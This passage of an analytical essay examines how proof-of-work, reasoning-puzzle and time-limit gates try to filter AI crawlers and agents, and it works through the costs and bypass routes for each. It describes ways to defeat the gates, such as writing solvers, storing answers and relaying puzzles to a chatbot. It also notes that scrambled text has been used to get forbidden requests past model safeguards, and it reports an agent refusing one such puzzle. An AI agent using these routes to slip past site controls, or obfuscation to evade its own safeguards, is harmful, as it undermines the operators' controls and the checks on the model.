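The default settings moved in the same direction. The release notes *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* describe a suspicion score for each client. Ordinary browsers get a puzzle that requires only two leading zeros and takes about 256 hashes, and some less suspicious clients get a check with no hashing. This is close to Liu and Camp's proposal because evidence other than the puzzle sets the difficulty. Computing 256 hashes takes too little work to matter to anybody, and a pass shows mainly that the client could run the check.

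That evidence holds only until crawler operators add a solver, which is mostly a one-time software cost. If adding one takes $1,000 of a programmer's time and only ten of the sites an operator wants use Anubis, the solver costs $100 per site. Spread over Ormandy's 11,508 sites, it costs about nine cents per site. A gate that works well while few sites use it can therefore fail because it becomes popular. Brucker (2025) expected this in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, a message to a software mailing list, writing that Anubis was helping the servers cope much better, but that its puzzles took little compute, so crawlers would add a solver once enough websites used them.

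Codeberg, a non-profit host for software projects, announced in August 2025 that AI crawlers seemed to have learned how to solve Anubis's challenges (moelf, *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis*, Hacker News). *What Is Anubis?* (Pim, 2026), an article for a company that sells scraping tools, dates Anubis's release to January 2025, about seven months earlier. Codeberg ended that wave of crawling by blocking a list of network addresses. A configuration mistake had kept it from applying the list to the pages behind Anubis.

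Writing the solver has since become easier. Zakaria was using a language model to help with a change to Linux and asked it to read a discussion in the project's mailing-list archive, which Anubis protects. Anubis delayed the model only until it had written a program to solve the puzzle. Anubis had earlier turned Ormandy away from the same archive for not using a desktop browser. It also shuts out text-only browsers and news-feed readers, which don't run JavaScript. Judged as a test of whether a person is present, Anubis wrongly rejected Ormandy and wrongly accepted the AI agent working for Zakaria.

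### Making machines more equal

Much of the crawler's advantage comes from better hardware and faster code. Researchers noticed this gap in the email schemes, where an old computer might need many times as long as a new one to solve the same puzzle. *Moderately Hard, Memory-Bound Functions*, by Martín Abadi, Mike Burrows, Mark Manasse and Ted Wobber, proposed memory-bound functions as a remedy in 2003, and Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg developed the idea in the same year. Their puzzles make the computer look up values in a table too large for the small, fast memory on its processor. Each lookup has to wait for the main memory, whose speed varies much less between cheap and expensive computers than arithmetic speed does.

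Anubis adopted a related approach in 2026, which Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*. It is an optional puzzle based on argon2id, a function that uses a large block of memory for each attempt. Graphics processors can compute thousands of simple hashes at once, but here they would need a separate block of memory for every parallel attempt, and Iaso expects this to defeat solvers that rely on them. The puzzle runs in WebAssembly, a code format that browsers execute much faster than ordinary JavaScript, so the person's disadvantage should shrink as well. In *I hate compilers*, Iaso worried about locking out visitors who have WebAssembly turned off.

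If the new puzzle removed the hardware gap entirely, a pass would take everyone one second. NobodyNada calculated that 500,000 passes would then need 138 hours of computing and cost $2 to $3. That is at least twenty times more than before, but still only about 0.0005 cents a pass. A person whose time is worth $15 an hour loses 0.4 cents by waiting that second. An hour of a person's time costs about 650 times as much as an hour of a rented processor, and a memory-bound function can't change that. It does make the test fairer to people with old phones, which is a good reason to use it.

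### Adding a picture puzzle

A hash puzzle can also be required before a test that does try to identify people. In *NGCAPTCHA* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the browser first solves a four-zero hash puzzle, which takes one or two seconds, and then shows six images, from which the visitor must pick the right two or three. The images contain visual illusions that people see through easily. All ten human testers succeeded on their first attempt, usually in three to five seconds. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

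Ding and colleagues acknowledge that proof of work alone cannot reliably distinguish people from AI agents, so that depends on the images. They expect the hashing to make large campaigns impractical, and estimate that passing 100,000 times would take about 10^11 hashes and several days of computing. But 100,000 passes at 65,536 hashes each come to about 6.6 billion hashes, about a fifteenth of their estimate. Ormandy's free machine would finish them in 52 minutes, for about two cents. Paying human solvers to do the images would cost $50, at the 50 cents per thousand that Ding and colleagues quote.

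The hash puzzle doesn't do much to stop guessing either. There are 35 ways to choose two or three images out of six, so a program choosing at random would pass about once in 35 tries. Ding and colleagues argue that having to solve a new hash puzzle before each guess makes this impractical. But 35 hash puzzles take the free machine about one second and cost 0.0007 cents, far less than a human solver charges. A limit on failed attempts would be a much better defence, provided the attacker can't escape it by changing address. Machines may continue to have trouble recognising the images for a while, though the tests covered only three models from one company, the newest from late 2025.

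### Whether theory guarantees a minimum cost

All these calculations assume that nobody finds a shortcut. Cryptographers have looked for a way to solve SHA-256 puzzles faster than trial and error and haven't found one, but nobody has proved that none exists. In *Proofs of Work from Worst-Case Assumptions* (2018), Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan designed puzzles that a client can solve quickly only if some well-studied problem also has a fast solution. They also showed that solving many of these puzzles together takes almost as much work as solving them one by one, which is important against crawlers because they need passes in bulk.

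Their puzzles rest on three problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The third, orthogonal vectors, is to decide whether a collection of lists of zeros and ones contains two lists that never have a one in the same place. Computer scientists had long assumed that 3SUM needs about n² steps for n numbers and that shortest paths need about n³ steps for n points. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The paper's result does not cover orthogonal vectors.

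The lower exponents make almost no practical difference. For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1.1% larger than n^1.9992, and the overhead of a complicated new algorithm would almost certainly cancel the gain. The list would need 2^1250 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, before the new exponent halved the work. A puzzle based on 3SUM would therefore be as slow to solve today as it was in September 2026, but its guarantee is weaker. Ball and colleagues' argument still shows that the puzzle is roughly as hard as 3SUM, but nobody has proved that 3SUM is hard, and a later algorithm could reduce the exponent further.

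Even a proven minimum amount of work for a puzzle would be measured in steps, whereas a crawler's operator spends money and a person spends time. Anubis requires the same 65,536 hashes from a phone as from a data centre, but on Zakaria's figures the data centre finishes them a hundred times sooner.

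## Can a website make reasoning puzzles more cheaply than agents solve them?

A hash puzzle uses the client's processor but not an agent's language model, which is the expensive part of the agent. The reasoning gates that Kumar and colleagues proposed in September 2025 instead require the client to answer a word puzzle that takes a language model hundreds or thousands of tokens to solve. But a language model also writes the puzzles, so the server pays for tokens too. The generation ratio is the solver's cost divided by the server's.

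### Why the puzzle is a word game

Kumar and colleagues judge puzzles by four criteria. An *asymmetric* puzzle costs little to make and check but a lot to solve. A *scalable* one comes in many variations and adds little to the server's work. A *robust* one has no shortcut and doesn't give attackers a new way into the server. A *compatible* one has adjustable difficulty and works for any agent, including one that reads only text.

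Most familiar puzzles fail at least one criterion. Agents can already get past CAPTCHAs by imitating users. An agent can solve a hash puzzle without using any tokens. Templates can generate an endless variety of logic puzzles, but an agent can solve them with ordinary software instead of reasoning. To check a programming task, the server would have to run the client's code, which uses resources and exposes it to attacks. Problems in advanced science and mathematics are harder to solve with shortcuts, but experts have to write each one, and a model can memorise a fixed collection.

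Stories were more promising. A model can write murder mysteries in bulk, and the solver has to name the murderer. But earlier research had found that weak and strong models do about equally well on such stories, so an operator couldn't control the difficulty.

Kumar and colleagues settled on a text version of the rebus, in which the first letters of the answers to clues from a range of fields spell a hidden word. One of their easy examples has five clues. The ancient epic about the siege of Troy is the *Iliad* (I), the layering of social classes is stratification (S), and a straight unbroken path in geometry is a line (L). The anthropologists' method of immersive research is ethnography (E), and the study of human society is sociology (S). The client sends back "isles".

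Harder puzzles have longer words and vaguer clues. A medium example hides the word "majordomos". Its first clue describes the component that directs a computer's operations, which suggests "CPU" or "processor", but the answer has to start with M and is probably "microprocessor". The fourth clue describes motion that reaches its peak amplitude. Most people who know some physics would say "resonance", but the answer has to start with O. A model that takes the obvious answers to the first five clues gets C, A, J, R, R and has to go back and look for alternatives.

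That search takes place mostly in hidden reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible output, according to *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of agents that overspent. On a mix of easy and hard rebuses, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out long hidden reasoning before it answers), used about 4,500 tokens per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used about 400.

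Vague clues can also make a puzzle wrong. The instructions that Kumar and colleagues gave to the solving models include a worked example whose answer is "PECKAGE", because the clue for the second letter leads to "edema". Their printed example of a hard puzzle has eleven clues for the twelve-letter word "interverting", and none of the clues shown supplies the N. This may be a printing error, but if the stored puzzle has the same fault, a model that answers every clue correctly still has to guess the missing letter.

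### Building the bank

The server prepares its puzzles in advance. In the first stage, a generator model writes a puzzle and three models of different strength try to solve it. The generator is told to write a harder puzzle if too many models solve it for the intended level, or an easier one if the models that should solve it fail. A puzzle that only the strongest model solves becomes an example of a hard puzzle. The stage ends when there are enough examples at each level.

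In the second stage, the generator reads these examples, along with words and fields of knowledge drawn at random from long lists, and writes many puzzles. The random draw keeps it from overusing the same words. The generator went outside the lists about once in a thousand draws. A checking model then tests whether each puzzle has a solution, and the ones that pass go into a bank with their answers and difficulty labels.

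When a client arrives, the server picks a stored puzzle of the chosen difficulty and compares the reply with the stored answer. This takes almost no computing. The operator decides how many puzzles to set and how many correct answers to require. A client that passes can get access for the rest of its session.

### What the experiments found

The model that generates the puzzles has to be fairly capable. Of the puzzles GPT-4o wrote, 46% had no solution, compared with 4% for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and none for o3. A website that serves unsolvable puzzles rejects every honest agent that gets one, so a weak generator needs a good checker.

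Models generally failed more often on puzzles with harder labels. On the first-stage examples, GPT-4o solved 75% of the easy puzzles, 22% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. o3-mini solved 84%, 78% and 0%, and o3 solved 88%, 89% and 30%. These three models had helped assign the labels, which explains some of this pattern. On the second-stage puzzles, accuracy also fell with difficulty, and o3 did best except on the easy set, where o3-mini solved one more puzzle.

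The number of tokens per attempt hardly changed with difficulty. Averaged over the three models, it was 3,700 for easy puzzles, 4,500 for medium and 4,300 for hard. Hard puzzles therefore cost a client more mainly because it fails more often and has to try again. An operator who raises the difficulty also rejects more attempts by honest agents, and an agent that runs on a weaker model may never get in.

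Kumar and colleagues compared the tokens needed to write and to solve puzzles from the hardest set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning limited to 100 tokens, used 430 tokens to write a puzzle. Gemma, an open Google model without long reasoning, used 2,800 to reach a correct answer, 6.6 times as many. The average ratio for models without long reasoning was 5.2. Among reasoning models, o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle, and DeepSeek R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 46,000 to solve one. Kumar and colleagues report this ratio as 9.2 in their abstract. The average ratio for reasoning models was 6.4.

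### What the ratio of 9.2 counts

The 46,000 tokens seem to include failed attempts, since the charts on the project's website are titled "Generation Tokens Till Correct". In a separate test with puzzles of mixed difficulty, R1 used about 5,000 tokens per attempt and got 37% right. At that rate, 46,000 tokens would be about nine attempts.

Counting failures is reasonable, because a client that wants access has to pay for them. But the server has failures too, and it needs a checker to find them. The 430 tokens for Gemini fit a single puzzle, since a ten-clue rebus takes two or three hundred to write out and the reasoning limit allows another hundred. The 4,900 for o3-mini is therefore probably also for one puzzle, not a whole session. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the generation cost and give no separate figure for checking.

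If o3-mini also checked the puzzles, and checking took as many tokens as solving (about 4,800 for o3-mini), each usable puzzle would take (4,900 + 4,800)/0.96, or about 10,100 tokens. The ratio would fall from 9.2 to 4.6 for R1 and from 6.4 to 3.1 for the average reasoning model. Checking probably takes fewer tokens than solving, since a checker that already has the answer can go through the clues one by one. Making the first-stage examples also takes compute, but the server does it only once for the whole bank.

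The choice of solver matters more. R1 used the most tokens of any model, and an attacker would look for the one that uses the fewest. The next table shows the average number of tokens per correct answer on puzzles of mixed difficulty if a client keeps trying fresh puzzles, calculated by dividing the tokens per attempt by the share of correct answers. The last column divides that average by 4,900.

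| Solver | Tokens per attempt | Correct | Tokens per correct answer | Ratio to 4,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 400 | 37% | 1,100 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,600 | 35% | 4,600 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,400 | 50% | 6,800 | 1.4 |
| o3 | 4,500 | 61% | 7,400 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 4,800 | 57% | 8,400 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5,000 | 37% | 13,500 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o answers quickly and is often wrong, but with unlimited retries it passes using about a fifth as many tokens as o3-mini used to write a puzzle. The comparison is rough, because easier puzzles may take fewer tokens to write. If Gemini had written the mixed set at 430 tokens per puzzle, GPT-4o would have used 2.5 times as many tokens as the server. The operator can also shut GPT-4o out by using only hard puzzles, but o3-mini failed all of those too.

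Limiting retries would help the server, as would requiring clients to solve several puzzles in a row. With three in a row, GPT-4o's chance of passing falls to about 5% and o3's to about 23%. The rule favours the stronger model, but a legitimate client using o3 would still fail about three times out of four.

### From tokens to money

Kumar and colleagues count tokens because they think prices reflect sellers' commercial priorities, such as winning market share, and because token counts make it easier to compare open and closed models. Both reasons are fair if the aim is to compare how much models write. But an attacker pays the actual price, even if it is subsidized, and if a company offers a free chatbot to win customers, the attacker can paste the puzzle into it.

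The ratio in money is

(solver's tokens × solver's price per token) / (generator's tokens × generator's price per token).

At a token ratio of 9.2, the server pays more than the client if the solver's tokens cost less than about a ninth as much as the generator's. The threshold is between a sixth and a seventh at the average ratio of 6.4, and about a third at 3.1, the average with a costly checker. If R1's tokens cost half as much as o3-mini's, the token ratio of 9.2 becomes a cost ratio of 4.6.

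Price gaps of this size are common. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. If a server generates puzzles with Astra and a client solves them with Sol, the server's ratio of 6.4 falls to 1.6, and its ratio of 3.1 falls to 0.8. The server could also switch to Sol, but it needs a model good enough to write solvable puzzles, while the client needs only one that is right often enough to be worth retrying.

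A model that uses more tokens isn't necessarily more expensive or more capable either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured how much models wrote for each move in simple games. GPT-5 nano, one of the small, efficient models, wrote the most. Among the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote the least, and GLM-5.2 was among those that wrote the most. A gate that measures difficulty in tokens could require more tokens from a small model than from a large one, yet cost the small model's owner less money.

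The counts also leave out input tokens on both sides. The generator reads a set of example puzzles each time it writes a new one. A browsing agent may resend the page and its earlier steps to the model at every step, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drive the cost of agents in programming tasks. In the same study, the most expensive run of a task generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a single ratio doesn't show how much the cost varies. An attacker can avoid most of the input cost by extracting the puzzle and sending only that to a model, while an honest agent that follows its usual routine pays the full amount.

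### Using a puzzle more than once

The ratio applies to clients that solve the puzzle. A client that requests a puzzle and leaves spends nothing on solving it, but the server has still used up a puzzle. Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges in six hours on Tumbleson's *Halo Infinite* site. If each had been a new rebus that took 4,900 tokens to make, at $10 per million tokens, the site would have spent about $23,000, nearly all of it on clients that never replied.

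A small site could therefore hardly afford a new puzzle for every request, and the bank lets it reuse each one. Serving a puzzle to k clients divides the server's cost per client by k and multiplies the ratio by k. But a client that has solved a puzzle once can store the answer. Suppose the server sets puzzles for a million passes, a solution takes 46,000 tokens, and tokens cost $10 per million on both sides.

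| | Server pays | Client pays if it solves every time | Client pays if it stores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new puzzle for each pass | $49,000 | $460,000 | $460,000 |
| 10,000 puzzles, 100 uses each | $490 | $460,000 | $4,600 |

When a website reuses puzzles, the ratio of the client's cost to the server's rises from about nine to about 940 for clients that solve every puzzle they receive. For a client that stores its answers, the ratio stays at about nine, because the client solves each puzzle once and the server writes each one once. That client's cost per pass drops from 46 cents to less than half a cent, while occasional visitors, who rarely see the same puzzle twice, still pay 46 cents.

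The attacker doesn't need to solve the whole bank. If the server lets a client abandon a puzzle and ask for another, an attacker that has paid $460 for answers to 1,000 puzzles can keep asking until it gets one of them, which takes ten requests on average. A limit on abandoned puzzles would stop this if the attacker couldn't change its address.

An operator can limit the reuse of answers by retiring puzzles early. If one client makes 1% of all requests and each puzzle is retired after 50 uses, the client gets each puzzle 0.5 times on average and still has to solve about 79% of the puzzles it receives. This works only if no client makes a large share of the requests and clients don't pool their answers. But crawlers often make up most of a site's traffic, and the services that now sell CAPTCHA solutions could easily sell a list of answers.

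Kumar and colleagues concede that generating the puzzles costs more than they would like and that small sites would struggle to afford it. They expect large firms, such as the companies that sell language models, to maintain banks of puzzles and offer them as a service. Sharing a bank among many sites would lower the cost for each, but a stolen answer would then be useful on all of them. The companies that sell models would also earn money from the tokens other people buy to get through their gates. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that gates increase energy use on both sides, and suggest that future puzzles might make the computation useful.

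A website can make puzzles from templates, like those behind the receptor puzzle, without paying for tokens. Making a new puzzle for every request costs almost nothing and makes stored answers useless. Xu and Li warn that a client that sees enough puzzles may work out the templates and the questions. Xu and colleagues also build each test from a fresh random seed and make each round depend on the one before, so that a client can't replay an old session. In both designs, the operator has to protect its method of making puzzles, rather than a list of answers as it would with a puzzle bank.

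### Making the solver cheaper

Kumar and colleagues tested two ways an attacker might make a model better at the gates. One was to show the model many solved puzzles before it tried a new one. The other was to train the model further on such puzzles (fine-tuning).

| Model | Unaided | With solved examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | 24% | 26% |
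| Llama 3.1 | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 (4b) | 4% | 9% | 5% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the gains from solved examples as modest and the results of fine-tuning as mixed, with no clear trend in token use after fine-tuning. But a higher pass rate lowers the cost of each pass. Gemma's improvement from 4% to 9% more than halves its output cost per pass, though the longer prompt with the examples offsets some of the saving. None of the four models was a reasoning model, and the paper does not establish what an attacker with large resources could do.

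A solver could spend less by using the fact that the answer is an English word. Suppose a quick model finds the right first letter for each clue 90% of the time. It gets all ten letters of a ten-letter word right 35% of the time, which happens to be close to GPT-4o's score. But it gets at least nine right 74% of the time, and a spelling checker can usually repair one wrong letter, such as by changing "PECKAGE" to "package". The pass rate could double without using more tokens. This calculation assumes that mistakes on different clues are independent, and Kumar and colleagues did not test an attack like this. They suspect that reasoning models gain from the same fact, because a string of letters that isn't a word prompts the model to go back and correct itself.

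A server can also cheaply raise a solver's costs by using a template to wrap a puzzle in a story, perhaps doubling the client's bill. In the study of simple games, GPT-5 nano wrote about 7,200 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 15,500 when the same game was presented as a story. Across models, the quality of play changed much less than the number of tokens. However, a short script can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a client equipped with one could solve the puzzle without using any tokens.

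### Later models

The newest solvers in these experiments date from the first half of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models, and the project's site shows no newer results. Newer models could change the headline number substantially. If R1 used 46,000 tokens because it made about nine attempts, a model that writes as much per attempt but solves the puzzle on the first would need only about 5,000, roughly as many as o3-mini uses to generate a puzzle. Better models should also generate puzzles with fewer tokens and fewer mistakes, so it's hard to say whether solvers or puzzle generators would gain more.

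*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes a defence against language models that run scams, which also works by making the opponent's model spend tokens. The defender poses as a victim and asks the scammer's model for something long and difficult, such as a piece of mathematical software, then for a strict audit of it, then for a complete rewrite. Each request contains the previous version and its criticism, so the model has more to read each time. If each round added 3,000 tokens to the history, the model would have reread a total of 135,000 tokens by the tenth round.

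The defender in that scheme has no answer to prepare or check, because it doesn't need to know whether the software works. A reasoning gate can't save money this way, because a client could then get in by sending back nonsense. The scammer also keeps the model in the conversation in the hope of robbing somebody, whereas a crawler that reaches an expensive gate can move on to another site, which is what the gate's operator wants.

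### Ten people and four agents

The cheapest solver might also be a person. To test this, Kumar and colleagues asked ten people to pass a gate without help from a language model, and compared them with agents running on o3 and o3-mini. Some agents used a browser, and others connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call online services directly.

| Client | Passed | Average time |
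|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| o3-mini through a browser | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| o3 through a browser | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| o3-mini through MCP | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| o3 through MCP | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

A person with internet access takes 11 minutes per attempt and succeeds six times in ten, so each pass takes about 18 minutes. The wages and solving times that Motoyama and colleagues reported for 2010 work out to roughly 19 cents an hour. Even at that rate, a pass would cost about 6 cents, compared with the 0.1 to 0.4 cents that Paul and colleagues give for an ordinary CAPTCHA. So hiring people is a poor way past the gate. GPT-4o would cost about one cent per correct answer, at 1,100 tokens and $10 per million. But the human results come from ten volunteers who were told not to use language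 models, and a paid worker would have every reason to ignore such a rule.

The agents' results suggest that each pass took far fewer tokens than the 46,000 in the headline comparison. On mixed puzzles o3-mini was right 57% of the time, so if each pass had required one correct answer on the first attempt, the chance of ten passes in a row would have been about 0.4%. The puzzles in this trial must have been easier, or the rule for passing more lenient. In 17 seconds, even a model that writes 300 tokens a second produces only about 5,000, a ninth of the headline figure. At 17 seconds per pass, a single agent could pass about 5,000 times a day, and its owner could run a hundred agents.

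Kumar and colleagues designed the gates to slow agents down, and they don't claim that a pass identifies an agent. Since most people in the trial failed without internet access, a site that used the gates would also need another way in for visitors who have no agent. They would let these visitors log in with an account and a second proof of identity, or use attestation, a cryptographic proof supplied by the visitor's device. Attackers could use this other way in too, so the gate can't make a visit cost them more than the alternative does. If a fake account costs an attacker five cents and lasts for a thousand visits, no puzzle can make a visit cost more than 0.005 cents.

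## Can a time limit keep people out while letting agents in?

In the trial of reasoning gates, people took at least twice as long as the agents on average. aCAPTCHA, a test that Xu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, uses a deadline to exploit a similar difference in speed. A person and an agent can both read a technical report and answer a question about it, but only the agent can do so within seconds.

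### Three abilities and three rounds

Xu and colleagues score a client on three abilities, action, reasoning and memory, written ⟨x, r, s⟩. Each score is 1 if the client can use that ability within a time limit, τ, and 0 if it can't. An agent scores ⟨1,1,1⟩, a script that can't reason scores ⟨1,0,1⟩, and a person, who is too slow at all three, scores ⟨0,0,0⟩.

In the first round, the server sends a passage and a question. The printed example is a field report on five enzymes, four of which gave odd readings that turned out to be errors or flukes. The client has to name the fifth, PFK1, whose odd reading recurred in three separate tests. An early finding in the report points to a different enzyme, but a later sentence retracts that finding.

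The second passage refers back to the first without naming the answer, with phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". It may also overturn the earlier conclusion. The third passage depends on both. A client that has forgotten the earlier rounds can't tell which enzyme the questions are about, and a client can't give the three rounds to three helpers at once. A wrong or late answer ends the session.

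The prototype allows 15 seconds per round and 120 seconds per session. The server estimates the network delay from the exchange that opens the connection and subtracts it from the client's time, so a distant agent isn't at a disadvantage.

A language model wrote the passages in advance, four cases in each of five fields such as biochemistry and food safety. Each case has three parts, and each part has three possible questions, so there are 5 × 4 × 3³ = 540 different sessions. These sessions use only 180 different questions, and a client that had stored the answers would need no reasoning. Xu and colleagues advise operators to retire passages once they have been exposed.

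They also publish instructions that would let one agent test another by writing new passages on the spot. This removes the stored answers but makes testing expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra prices, writing three passages of average length costs the testing agent about 8 cents. The tested agent pays about 3 cents to read them, even if it rereads the earlier passages in every round, plus the cost of its reasoning. An attacker could run up another agent's bill just by asking for tests.

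### How long a person needs

Xu and colleagues calculate the least time a person would need for one round as

T = L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9 seconds,

where L is the number of tokens in the passage and A the number in the answer. Five tokens a second is roughly the average speed of silent reading. The 0.35 seconds is the time people take to make a simple decision in laboratory experiments. Typing 40 words a minute produces about 0.9 tokens a second. The average passage has 682 tokens and the longest answer about ten, so

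T = 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds.

Three rounds would take 444 seconds, nearly four times what the session allows.

Xu and colleagues call this a strict lower bound because it leaves out thinking and rereading, but it assumes an average reader and an average passage. An average reader would need 82 seconds for the shortest passage, which has 352 tokens, and a fast reader would need less. Even so, no one could read a passage in under 15 seconds. Reading the average passage that fast would take well over 2,000 words a minute, about ten times the normal speed.

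Searching the passage is more promising, since reading it accounts for 92% of the 148 seconds. One question about the enzyme report asks which "alert tier" the faulty enzyme received, and that phrase appears in the passage right next to the answer, "amber". A person who reads the question first (about four seconds) and types the answer (under two) has nine seconds left to search the page for "tier", which might be enough. Most answers are probably harder to find this way, and the person would have to succeed three times in a row. Still, the formula gives no minimum time for someone who answers without reading the passage.

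### What the trials measured

Xu and colleagues simulated 500 people instead of testing real ones. They drew random passage lengths, reading speeds and thinking times, and got a median of about 250 seconds per round. None of the simulated people could have come close to the 15-second limit, because the simulation capped reading speed at five tokens a second and added at least 6.5 seconds for thinking and rereading. The fastest possible person needed 77 seconds before typing anything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with real people would give the limit stronger support.

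The agent's times were measured, but for only one agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and received only the server's address and a description of the task. Over 20 sessions, its median time was 7.1 seconds per round, about a twenty-first of the calculated human time. Xu and colleagues had projected a gap of more than a hundredfold, because a model reads a whole passage in under a second and writes each token in 20 to 50 milliseconds. At those speeds, a ten-token answer should take less than two seconds. The agent probably spent the other five seconds or so on hidden reasoning and on operating its tools.

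Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the passages and the questions. An agent running on a different model might interpret an ambiguous passage differently and fail more often.

Xu and colleagues report that 18 of the 20 sessions, or 90%, met the 15-second limit. This counts every session whose slowest recorded round was fast enough, whether or not the answers were right. Twenty full three-round sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the trial recorded only 47 because some sessions ended early on wrong answers. Every session has at least one recorded round, so none is missing more than two, and the 13 missing rounds must come from at least seven sessions. At most 13 of the 20 sessions, or 65%, can therefore have passed.

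The true figure is probably lower, since an agent could also fail in the third round. If the agent passes each round with the same probability q, a session lasts 1 + q + q² rounds on average. The observed average of 2.35 rounds gives a q of about 0.76 and a chance of about 45% of passing all three rounds, so the test would falsely reject this agent in more than half of its sessions. An agent can start a new session after failing, and at that rate it would need a little over two sessions per pass on average. But the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the agent completes the test reliably.

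Later measurements suggest that speed isn't the obstacle. Xu and Li gave eight newer models reports of 591 to 1,090 words, mostly longer than aCAPTCHA's passages, and the models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Each request went directly to a model, with one question and no tools. Xu and Li set no time limit because their test is meant to exclude scripts.

### What the proof assumes

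Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that aCAPTCHA is sound, meaning that it keeps out clients that lack any of the three abilities. They assume that such a client has at most a small probability ε of solving a puzzle within the time limit, and conclude that it has at most probability ε of passing the test. Since passing the test means solving a puzzle within the time limit, the conclusion restates the assumption. They link the two by imagining a go-between that hands the puzzle to the client and returns its answer unchanged.

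Von Ahn and colleagues' 2003 definition bases a CAPTCHA's security on a separate problem that researchers already agree is hard. aCAPTCHA does not rely on such a problem, so the evidence for its security has to come from trials.

A second theorem is that a capable agent passes with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that it answers wrongly or too slowly. This holds for any test if δ is large enough. For Claude Code, δ is about 55% by the estimate above.

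Another problem is that the definitions count a person who finds a way to pass as an agent, so the test can never falsely accept a person. An operator who wants to keep people out needs a definition of an agent that doesn't depend on the test.

### A person with an agent

The easiest way for a person to pass is to use a language model. Xu and colleagues' own figures suggest that a person can do this by hand within the limit, although they argue that a person anywhere in the chain will make it too slow. Someone who pastes the passage into a chatbot doesn't have to read it, but still has to make a decision (0.35 seconds), wait for the model (1.4 to 6.1 seconds for Xu and Li's models) and type the answer. The prototype's answers have at most 20 characters, which take about six seconds to type at 40 words a minute.

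| How the client answers | Time per round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads a passage of average length | 148 s | Calculated |
| Person reads the shortest passage | 82 s | Calculated |
| Person pastes the passage into a chatbot | 8–12 s, plus copying and switching windows | Calculated from measured model times |
| Claude Code | 7.1 s (median) | Measured |

Nobody has timed people copying a task into a chatbot and copying the answer back, and it might well take them more than 15 seconds. But a small browser extension could do the copying. Xu and colleagues estimate that any limit between 16 and 89 seconds would give over 95% of agents enough time and admit under 5% of people. That estimate assumes that people read the task themselves. A limit of 60 seconds would suit slower agents, but it would also give a person with a chatbot time to spare.

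The person could also leave the whole test to an agent, and Xu and colleagues concede that they can't exclude someone who passes with the help of tools. A pass is evidence that something on the connection read and replied at the speed of a language model. The person can take over once the agent has passed. Testing every message would only make the person run the agent each time, which would cost a few cents and take perhaps half a minute.

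A person directing an agent is a problem for a social network that promises conversations among machines, but not for a company that wants agents as customers.

### Browser Use's sign-up test

Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried its own timed puzzle in 2026. Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot* that the test chose a type of arithmetic problem, a set of numbers and a language at random. It spelled out the numbers in that language, then mixed capital and lowercase letters, added symbols throughout the text and broke up the words.

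In the published example, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other while a bird flies back and forth between them. The numbers are written in Toki Pona, a constructed language with a tiny vocabulary. The trains close the distance at 118 miles an hour, so they meet after 100/118 of an hour. The bird flies at 116 miles an hour, so it covers 98.31 miles. An agent that gave this answer before the puzzle expired could sign up by itself.

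Secilmis describes the test as a way to keep people out. But in the April 2026 Hacker News thread *Prove you are a robot*, lukasec wrote on the company's behalf that it was fine for a person to use an agent. People could also sign up by hand on the ordinary page. The test was meant to stop scripts from collecting free API keys (codes that let a program use the service) in bulk.

One reader in the thread solved a puzzle with numbers in Chinese characters largely by hand, though the reader's agent pointed out a mistake in the translation. Another reader guessed that over 100 million people would see only slightly jumbled arithmetic. How hard this test is for a person depends on which languages they can read, and that varies far more than reading speed.

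Some agents also had trouble with the puzzle. One reader reported that Claude Code refused it as an apparent breach of Anthropic's usage policy, and another that Google's Gemma 4 got stuck in an endless loop. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the test can reject agents for reasons other than speed or ability. People have used scrambled text to get forbidden requests past a model's safeguards, so a cautious agent has some reason to refuse such text.

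Browser Use had retired the test by August 2026, without giving a reason or publishing pass rates. It now tells people to create an API key themselves and hand it to their agent. Agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can use a payment system called x402 instead.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

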